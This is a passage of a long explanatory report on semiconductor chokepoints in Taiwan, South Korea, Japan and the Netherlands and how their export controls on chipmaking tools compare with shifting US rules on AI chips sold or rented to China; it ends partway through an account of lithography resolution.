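# Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as semiconductor chokepoints, and how their export policies differ from US controls on AI chips

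## How AI chips are made and how export controls reach other countries

Artificial intelligence runs on specialised processors that no country makes alone. Firms in four places outside the United States carry out steps that hardly anyone else can: contract chipmaking in Taiwan, memory in South Korea, lithography machines in the Netherlands, and chipmaking equipment and materials in Japan. Each step is a chokepoint, meaning that so few firms can perform it that the state governing them can deny it to others. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls, legal limits on selling goods, software or know-how abroad, to keep China from getting the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Here, an AI chip means a processor powerful enough to fall under the US export rules on advanced computing.

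American controls only work if the other four governments apply similar rules or if US law binds their firms directly. Both happen, but unevenly. The allies have often adopted their rules later than Washington, covered fewer goods or given officials more discretion to approve exports. As of early December 2026, Congress is about to vote on the MATCH Act, part of the annual defence bill, which would require allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. How much the differences matter depends on what each country makes and how US regulations can bind a factory in Taiwan.

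### From design to finished server

The B300 is a data-centre processor from the American firm Nvidia. Nvidia's engineers design it with software mostly from two other American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and Nvidia owns no factory that could make it. Nvidia has a large lead over other designers. By mid-2026 its Blackwell families, which include the B300, held about half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date, according to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI reported in the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). For running AI agents, their share was about 73%, against 14% for the seventh generation of Google's own processor, the TPU.

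Design is nonetheless a step where substitutes exist. In China, US rules keep out Nvidia's best products, and Beijing makes companies seek approval to import even the permitted ones. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI processors there in the first half of 2026, and the Chinese electronics group Huawei shipped 572,000. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026), drawing on data from the market researcher IDC, put their shares at 34% and 28%. Unit counts overstate Huawei's position to the extent that each of its chips does less work. Huawei launched its first large AI processor only in 2019, and within seven years its shipments approached Nvidia's in a protected home market, but it cannot easily replace the factory that makes the chips.

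Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes Nvidia's chips, is the largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others). Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gave TSMC 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, Samsung of South Korea 6% and SMIC of China 5%. TrendForce put TSMC at 72.5% for the second quarter, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), within a point of Counterpoint's figure for the same quarter. TSMC's share depends far more on how the market is defined than on which researcher measures it. Galen Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) forecast that TSMC would take 44% in 2026 of a wider market that includes companies making their own non-memory chips. These figures cover more than AI chips, where TSMC's share is higher still because it makes nearly all of Nvidia's and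 Google's.

Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC at the leading edge. Both had products with 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) did not expect the first product with a TSMC-made one until the third. (Nanometre labels name generations of manufacturing technology and no longer measure any particular feature.) But Samsung's foundry share still slipped during the year, and Counterpoint Research said Samsung must improve its yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, before it can win advanced orders. Competing also takes a lot of money. TSMC put $40.64 billion into factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. TSMC's Arizona plant took more than four years to get from announcement to volume production,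 even though the company was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan. Samsung or Intel would probably need about as long to take over a large part of the world's AI orders, and a newcomer would need closer to a decade.

Inside the plant, a silicon wafer passes through hundreds of operations. Lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto the silicon with light, sets the pace. ASML of the Netherlands is the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind, and TSMC uses them for the B300. In the older kind, immersion deep ultraviolet (immersion DUV), which prints through a film of water, ASML has one competitor, Nikon of Japan, with a small share. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began selling EUV-printed chips in 2019. The work relied on German optics, an American light source and a great deal of customers' money. A rival would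 move faster, knowing that the machine can work, but would probably still need at least most of a decade, which makes lithography the slowest link in the chain to replace.

The other processing steps (depositing thin films, etching them away, cleaning, measuring) are less concentrated. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead them. These steps also include some narrow monopolies or near-monopolies, mostly Japanese: Tokyo Electron's machines for coating wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, Lasertec's tools for inspecting EUV masks, and the most advanced of the chemicals. Chinese firms such as Naura and AMEC already sell etching and deposition machines to Chinese factories, so replacement would take a year or two for a common etching tool but many years for the Japanese specialities. Even with a good substitute, a factory loses months proving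 that it does not spoil the product.

A B300 also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Epoch AI's estimates show how much this counts. By its model one GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia pairs with its own central processor, can serve eight times as many agent requests as the older H200, while its advantage in peak arithmetic is far more modest. Much of the difference comes from memory, links between chips and lower-precision arithmetic. (The model is generous. On a real system, the Chinese model Kimi K3, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives actual throughput of about half the calculated figure.)

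Three firms make practically all HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%, so an established memory maker can recover a lot of lost share in a year. Entering the market is harder. SK Hynix introduced the first HBM in 2013, and China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking. CXMT had 9% of the market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which HBM is built, in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). A firm with CXMT's base in DRAM might need three to five years to supply current generations in quantity, but this is a guess and depends heavily on which machines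 the firm can buy.

Packaging then joins the processor and memory. A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, so Nvidia splits the B300 into two large pieces of silicon, and TSMC mounts these alongside the memory stacks on a shared base that carries signals between them. TSMC calls the process CoWoS, and it has itself been a bottleneck. Zeng reported that TSMC had raised its monthly CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers, compared with 165,000 for all its 3-nanometre chip production. Taiwan's ASE and the American firm Amkor do related work, and Intel has a competing method. These firms could probably expand within two or three years if customers committed, which makes packaging easier to replace than any earlier step in the chain except design.

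In the last stage, assembly, contract manufacturers put the finished processors into servers with cooling, power supplies and network links. Taiwanese companies (Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron and its affiliate Wiwynn) assemble most of the world's AI servers, in plants from Taiwan to Mexico and Texas. Other companies could take over this work within a year or two, but assembly still matters for export controls because it turns chips into products that someone can ship to a prohibited customer.

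The replacement times above are rough estimates that nobody has tested. They also understate how far a country would fall behind, because global computing capacity would keep growing in the meantime. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, Luke Emberson found that the world's total capacity in AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held, the total would grow about 36-fold while a country spent three years replacing one link.

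### How a US rule binds a factory abroad

Governments treat this computing power as a military matter because the processors that train commercial AI models can also be used for weapons design and intelligence work. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified its controls by calling advanced chips and the tools to make them critical for developing weapons of mass destruction and advanced weapons systems (BIS, 2023). Its November 2026 announcement of a new rule applied the same concern to remote access, where a customer rents computing power in a third country without importing any chips (BIS, 2026). The announcement referred to AI chips as "super intelligence" chips, the administration's current phrase.

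BIS runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on exports of civilian goods with military uses. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything located in the United States, all US-origin goods wherever they are, and certain goods that foreigners make abroad. Whether an item "subject to the EAR" needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who is buying it and what it will be used for. An item outside the EAR needs no American licence, so the reach of the controls abroad depends on which foreign-made products the EAR cover.

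A foreign product can fall under US rules because of the US parts it contains. The de minimis threshold is the share of controlled US-origin content above which this happens. Content counts as controlled if it would itself need a licence to go to the same destination, so ordinary screws and cables do not add to the total. The threshold is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few countries under US embargo, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Some goods have no threshold, so any amount of the relevant US content is enough, and BIS has been adding to this group. The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies has no de minimis level. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes the effect as a "see-through" provision, meaning that the control follows a US-origin AI chip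 even after someone has built it into a foreign server.

Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims control over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, whatever parts they contain. A chip made in Taiwan with nothing American in it can still be subject to the EAR if the plant relies on American etching machines, or on machines built elsewhere from American technology. The regulation defines a "major component" of a plant as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory in the world has such equipment that is American or built from American technology.

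The foreign direct product rule is a family of rules, each with its own list of products and its own condition about destination or buyer. The Japanese company Timewell (2026) counted eleven in force in October 2026. A November rule then removed the one on AI model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) recorded. The advanced computing rule is the main one for AI chips. It covers chips above the performance limits and has applied to all destinations since January 2025. BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026 even as it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had introduced it.

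Some of the rules depend on the customer. The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and BIS attaches numbered footnotes to some entries. Footnote 1 dates from the 2020 measures that cut Huawei off from TSMC. BIS uses footnote 4 for Chinese supercomputing and AI-chip firms, and summarises the goods it covers as "any item" made with the specified American technology or equipment. Footnote 5, added in December 2024, covers chipmaking equipment for organisations tied to China's advanced chip production. All of these rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge", which in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape them simply by not asking.

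US law also requires US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents and US companies, to get permission for certain activities anywhere in the world. The older restrictions cover activities related to nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. In October 2022, BIS extended the requirement to supporting advanced chip factories in China, even if every item in the factory is foreign.

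Taiwanese and Dutch companies comply with US export controls partly because their own governments expect them to, but mainly because they cannot do without American supplies. BIS can bar a firm from dealing in anything subject to the EAR, or put it on the Entity List, and a chipmaker without American spare parts and design software would soon struggle to operate. The threat is strongest against firms that buy a lot from the United States and weakest against those that have already lost access, such as Chinese companies on the Entity List.

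### A machine with 5% American content

Suppose a company outside the United States builds an etching machine with $500,000 of controlled American parts, including one American-made control chip, and sells it for $10 million. The official formula, as given on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations, divides the value of the controlled US content by the value of the foreign product and multiplies by 100, which gives 5%.

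| Threshold | Where it applies | The 5% machine |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Most destinations, including China, when no special rule covers the machine | Outside the EAR on content |
| 10% | Embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba | Outside the EAR on content |
| Zero | Listed advanced chipmaking machines with an American chip inside, going to China or another country under a US arms embargo | Subject to the EAR |

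The 5% in the bottom row doesn't matter. A $50 American control chip would have the same effect as $500,000 of parts, if that type of chip is on the US control list.

If the company removes the machine's American content by buying the control chip from a foundry in Taiwan, the American share falls to zero and the machine no longer falls under any threshold for American content, but the foreign direct product rule can still apply. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two versions of this rule for chipmaking equipment. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) summarises them as one for foreign-made machines as such and one for items on their way to footnote 5 organisations. Both cover a machine that merely contains a product of a plant equipped with American technology, such as the Taiwanese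 control chip. The etching machine is therefore subject to the EAR, even with no American part, if it is an advanced type on the list and is going to China.

The version for footnote 5 covers a longer list of less advanced machines. As of August 2026, it also applies to any facility in China that makes advanced chips, whether or not the owner is on the Entity List. The same machine might therefore need no American licence for a Chinese plant making simple power chips, but need one for a nearby plant making advanced chips. Similarly, in the middle row of the table, a sale to Iran passes the 10% test but can still fall under a separate direct product rule for Iran.

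Whether the company needs a licence also depends on the country the machine ships from. BIS exempted shipments from a group of countries from both equipment rules because it expected their governments to run adequate controls of their own. When BIS published the group, it included Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea or Taiwan. Timewell, writing for Japanese exporters, explains that the equipment rules exempt goods shipped from Japan, but the advanced computing rule and the rules for footnotes 1 and 4 do not.

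The United States directly regulates foreign factories that make AI chips, and the home government's opinion makes little legal difference. For chipmaking machines from Japan and the Netherlands, its two most important equipment-making allies, it has mostly chosen to rely on those countries' own laws, so equipment those laws don't cover generally remains uncontrolled.

Certain immersion DUV machines are likewise subject to a zero threshold when the buyer will use them for advanced logic chips, unless the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. BIS notes in a footnote to the rule that Japan did so on 23 July 2023 and the Netherlands on 9 September 2024. The exception requires only listing, so a government that lists a machine can still license its export.

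### National regimes and where they part from Washington's

When the United States introduced its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, it acted alone. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, objected to these "novel and complex unilateral (i.e., U.S.-only) controls" in *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023). Its members had a commercial reason to complain, because foreign competitors could make the sales that American firms had to refuse, which is known as backfilling. But "unilateral" was a fair description, and it was a departure from normal practice, in which countries coordinate such controls.

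Export control lists normally come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, founded in 1996, that agrees on lists of arms and of civilian goods with military uses. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are members. China and Taiwan are not, though Taiwan's own list largely follows the same model. Members decide by consensus, and Russia is one of them, so updating the lists has been very difficult since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They agree only on what to list, and each decides for itself whether to license a given sale, whereas members of CoCom, the arrangement's Cold War predecessor, could veto one another's exports to the Soviet bloc. A government that wants to control something new without waiting for Russia to agree has to add it to a national list, as Japan and the Netherlands did with lithography.

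In those national lists, Japan and the Netherlands controlled their machines "for all regions", in the words of the BIS footnote, and named no country, while American rules name destinations, companies and even types of factory. US regulations also usually state in advance how officials will review a licence application, with a presumption of denial for the most sensitive cases. In Japan and the Netherlands, the ministry decides each application on broad security grounds and seldom publishes the result, so outsiders cannot tell from the list what China is able to buy.

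Most governments also lack anything like the foreign direct product rule. Dutch and Japanese licence requirements apply mainly to goods and technology leaving the country, so they may not cover a machine that a subsidiary builds and ships from another country. An American engineer who helps run an advanced chip factory in China may be breaking US law, but a Dutch engineer doing the same job with publicly available knowledge and locally bought tools would generally not be breaking Dutch export law. South Korea and Taiwan do prosecute people who carry chip technology to China, but under laws against leaking trade secrets and protected technologies, which require the prosecutor to show that something was taken. The European Union and Japan have catch-all clauses that let officials stop unlisted goods with a military use, but these may not cover sales to a commercial chip factory, which is not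 obviously a military customer.

An ally's controls can fall short of US controls in four ways. Its list may omit a machine that the United States controls, or include the machine but not its servicing (repair, spare parts, software updates and technical support after the sale). Its rule may take effect later, which gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Its licensing may be easier, so more goods get through even when the lists match. Or its enforcement may be weaker, with fewer investigators, lower penalties or less attention to what happens to a product after the first sale. Lists and effective dates are public and easy to compare. Licensing and enforcement are visible mostly through trade statistics and occasional prosecutions, so estimates of their effect are much less certain.

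An ally's controls can also be stricter than those of the United States. Japan requires a licence to export a machine on its national list to any region, including places where the comparable American machine would need none. An ally's rule may also stay unchanged after the United States relaxes its own, and the United States has both tightened and relaxed its controls on AI chips.

The four governments share several conflicting motives. China is a very large customer for chips and machines, and lost sales reduce the revenue companies use to develop their next products, which also threatens jobs and tax receipts. China can also retaliate by withholding raw materials or punishing a country's firms in the Chinese market, which would hurt a smaller economy sooner than the American one. Governments dislike having foreign officials decide what their companies may sell, especially when American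 competitors stand to gain, and a minister who appears to take orders from Washington can lose support at home. But all four depend on the United States for security, the Netherlands through NATO, Japan and South Korea through treaties, and Taiwan through arms sales and a deliberately ambiguous commitment. Some officials in all four also share Washington's worry about Chinese military power and would want some controls even without American pressure. The balance among these motives differs by country and has changed with who was in office and what China had just done.

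## The United States: rules on AI chips that tightened, loosened and tightened again

American policy on finished AI chips has shifted under the same pressures. The Biden administration tightened its rules in October 2022, October 2023 and January 2025. The Trump administration has since dropped the January 2025 rule, blocked and then permitted sales of one Nvidia chip, allowed sales of a far stronger one, and in November 2026 limited the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. An ally trying to match American policy would have had to change its own rules about once a year.

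### Thresholds, and chips designed to fit under them

The rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The measure, which BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers in those operations. Nvidia's A100, its main data-centre processor at the time, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and kept selling the chip to China as the A800. It later did much the same to the more powerful H100, which became the H800.

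In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for links, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the replacement, a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from combining many small chips to match a large prohibited one. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Anyone selling to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo needed a licence wherever the company operated, and BIS would normally refuse it. Sales to much of the Middle East and Central Asia also needed licences, though BIS would normally approve those.

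For most chips, a lower tier of the 2023 rules began at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density was 3.2 or more. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It could do about 15% as much arithmetic as the H100, but its memory was larger and faster, which matters a great deal for running a finished model rather than training a new one. The thresholds did not include memory speed, so Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence.

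### The AI Diffusion Rule

The 2023 rules left most of the world free to buy American AI chips. A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for every destination but exempted some countries by group. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups. Eighteen allies could import chips without limit. Macau, China and 22 other countries under arms embargo could expect to be refused licences. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s, and could get up to twice that by making security commitments to Washington.

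Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan among the eighteen. The rule also exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or roughly 1,700 H100s. Large cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world if they kept at least 75% of their AI chips in the United States and allied countries.

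Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. The Trump administration objected that the rule relegated dozens of friendly countries to second-class status. Also on 13 May, BIS tightened its policy by warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law.

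BIS promised a replacement "in the future", and it took 18 months. Meanwhile, the withdrawal cast doubt on whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China still applied. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the administration had left this gap open for a year, and that it was unclear how many chips had been shipped through it. BIS disputed that there had been a gap. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that the requirement still stood, and a spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that it had been in place since 2023. BIS did not tell data centres to stop using chips they had already received. Whatever the correct legal reading, sellers had reason to think such sales were lawful during that year, so the gap was partly real.

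### The H20, the H200 and Nvidia's withdrawal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia treated this as a ban and wrote off about $4.5 billion. Within months its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded President Trump to reverse the decision and agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By late August the government had still not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). By then Beijing was discouraging purchases on security grounds, and Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the chip.

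Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a full-strength data-centre processor one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Its TPP of 15,832 is more than three times the 2022 threshold and almost seven times the H20's. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* estimated its performance at only about twice the H20's. Both comparisons can be fair. The H200's memory is only modestly faster than the H20's, so its advantage is smallest in work limited by memory speed and greatest in training.

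BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Officials would now review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, just under the limit.

The conditions were strict on paper. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The exporter also had to certify that the sales would not divert foundry capacity from chips for American users, which is hard to demonstrate because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related processes. Chinese buyers had to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and a laboratory in the United States had to test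 the chips before export.

Chips could not go straight from Taiwan to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that only exports from the United States qualified for case-by-case review, while BIS still presumed denial for shipments from anywhere else. On the same day, Trump imposed a 25% duty on such chips when they passed through the United States. Sending them through the country therefore let American laboratories inspect them and the government collect the duty. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a duty on imports is on firmer legal ground than the 15% share of H20 revenue.

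*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defending the sales as a way to strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing wanted these companies to use domestic processors and held back permission for large imports. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

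On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports quarterly sales of $2.4 billion for licensed products from the H200's generation, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), so Nvidia may have lost few sales by stopping.

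On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing rejects the report. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November, and that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. The episode increased support in both parties for tighter controls, but the January licensing policy remains in place, so Nvidia could apply to resume sales.

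### A limit on rented computing power

As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and some of their data centres rented computing power to Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

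The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, multiplied by 8), so a data centre can give these companies access to up to 757 H100s without crossing the limit. The number is much smaller for newer chips, according to figures from National Law Review.

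| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | US policy on sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (same TPP as the H100) | 15,832 | 758 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | Presumption of denial |

This limit is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in late 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP. The limit is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary customer import each year without a licence, though that allowance applied to purchases rather than rented access. A small Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips to run a model or experiments.

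BIS expects sellers to check their customers' customers. A company selling servers to a data centre in, say, Japan must find out how the data centre screens its customers and whether those customers have Chinese owners. If the operator cannot or will not answer, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping, or BIS will presume that it knew of a prohibited use. An operator that bought its chips legally still needs authorisation if it later rents too much of their capacity to Chinese firms. BIS counts capacity across linked sites, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. It exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, provided the supplier reports the arrangement.

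According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), data centres already supplying a "significant volume" must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, but BIS does not define the phrase. BIS also leaves unclear whether operators must count separate Chinese customers together. For example, two unrelated start-ups that each rent 400 H100s use about 6.3 million TPP apiece, well within the limit, but about 12.7 million together.

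BIS may also have to defend its legal authority. It says the 2023 rules already covered a data centre if a Chinese company was the buyer behind the purchase or used more than half of its computing power, and it has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to regulate remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. A court might be more willing to let BIS control the movement of chips between countries than what their owners do with them afterwards.

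The rule also requires licences to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if their suppliers report each month. A Japanese cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor there can receive without one. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement, with exceptions for approved entities. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are on neither list, but their data centres must observe the limit on Chinese customers. Foundries and packaging firms also face new checks on who designed the chips they handle.

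The November rule repealed the Diffusion Rule, but this had little immediate effect because BIS had never enforced the country groups and allocations. The four allies lost a formal exemption that they no longer needed.

Officials in Washington also disagreed about tightening. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, and that Trump suggested Commerce might have delayed to avoid damaging relations with China. On the day BIS released the rule, Trump said that selling less advanced chips "is a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

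### Two bills on AI chips

Congress may now take some of these decisions away from the president. House and Senate negotiators have agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported in Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, had approved the plan the day before. Both chambers still have to pass the final package, and the president has to sign it. The chances are good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got negotiators to drop, at a late stage, the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips.

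The AI Overwatch Act began as a way for Congress to review export licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The original bill would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports, giving lawmakers time to block them with a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president could have vetoed such a resolution, which would have limited Congress's power to stop exports.

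The measure, as Eastland now describes it, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese AI firms. The administration already refuses to license Blackwell sales, so the ban would mainly stop a president from allowing them as a concession in negotiations with Beijing. The H200, a generation older, would apparently remain available under licence.

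The Chip Security Act deals with chips that leave the United States legally and then disappear. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, including to allies. An industry group that included Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign customers that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its software, which can report a processor's location for US government audits. The announcement makes the group's objection hard to sustain, although a customer determined to smuggle chips would presumably try to disable the software or make it report a false location.

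### Licensed chips and forbidden machines

A Dutch or Japanese official could complain that Washington wants ASML and Tokyo Electron to give up Chinese customers, yet has allowed Nvidia to sell to China and arranged to tax the sales. The sacrifices are also unequal, since ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, ten times the share that licensed chips contributed to Nvidia's in the quarter to October. Taiwan and South Korea have less to complain about. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 and Korean firms supply memory for it, so both countries gain when Washington allows its sale.

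The complaint does not explain much of the gap between American and allied controls. Japan and the Netherlands had both added immersion DUV machines to their export control lists before the United States began to loosen its rules, so their earlier delays and preference for flexible licensing cannot have been a response to the later approval of H20 or H200 sales. But the American reversals do make further restrictions harder to defend at home. A minister who costs a national company a large contract has to tell parliament why the sale was dangerous, and that is harder when the United States allows powerful AI chips to be sold to Alibaba.

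The American reply is that selling chips carries different risks from selling the machines that make them. A shipment of H200s adds a fixed amount of computing power, which soon becomes small compared with what newer chips provide, and the United States can stop the next shipment. A lithography machine can keep printing chips for a decade or more, and the engineers who run it keep what they learn even if exports are later banned. Suppose a Chinese factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large processors, and a third of the processors work. It would make 200,000 working processors a month. If each did 40% of the work of an H200, the factory could match the computing power of the 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong every seven and a half months. These numbers are only illustrative, and the factory would also need high-bandwidth memory, but they show why Washington might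 license chip sales and oppose machine sales.

I think this reply is mostly right about the long run but weaker about the next few years. If the most dangerous uses of AI arrive soon, 600,000 good processors today could matter more than a production line that reaches full output in 2029. American officials also justify chip sales partly by saying that China should depend on American technology, and ASML could make a similar argument for keeping Chinese factories dependent on Dutch machines and spare parts. Selling China finished chips while denying it the tools to make its own can look to the Dutch government like protection for Nvidia.

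However, the United States is asking its allies to accept restrictions on chipmaking equipment that it already applies to its own companies. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA also have to turn down advanced Chinese factories, and they lose business to Japanese and Dutch competitors that fill the orders instead. The comparison with Nvidia's chips is therefore less damaging to the US position than it first appears.

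## The Netherlands: licences for ASML's lithography machines

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. It has sold China many immersion DUV machines, and since 2023 the Dutch government has restricted exports of these model by model. The Dutch and US governments disagree mostly about which of these older machines to withhold and whether ASML should keep those already in China running. Both questions depend on how fine a pattern a machine can print and how accurately it can align a second pattern with the first.

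### How finely a machine can print

A short formula gives the width of the finest line that a lithography machine can print:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature size. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the angle of the light and the chemistry of the coating on the wafer. ASML puts the physical limit of k1 at 0.25.

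That limit comes from diffraction. The mask, a stencil that carries the pattern, splits the light into separate beams, and the closer together its lines are, the wider the beams spread. The lens has to collect at least two beams to recreate the lines on the wafer. The spacing from one line to the next is smallest when the two beams enter at opposite edges of the lens, where it equals λ / (2 × NA). Half of that spacing is line and half is gap, so the narrowest line is a quarter of λ / NA.

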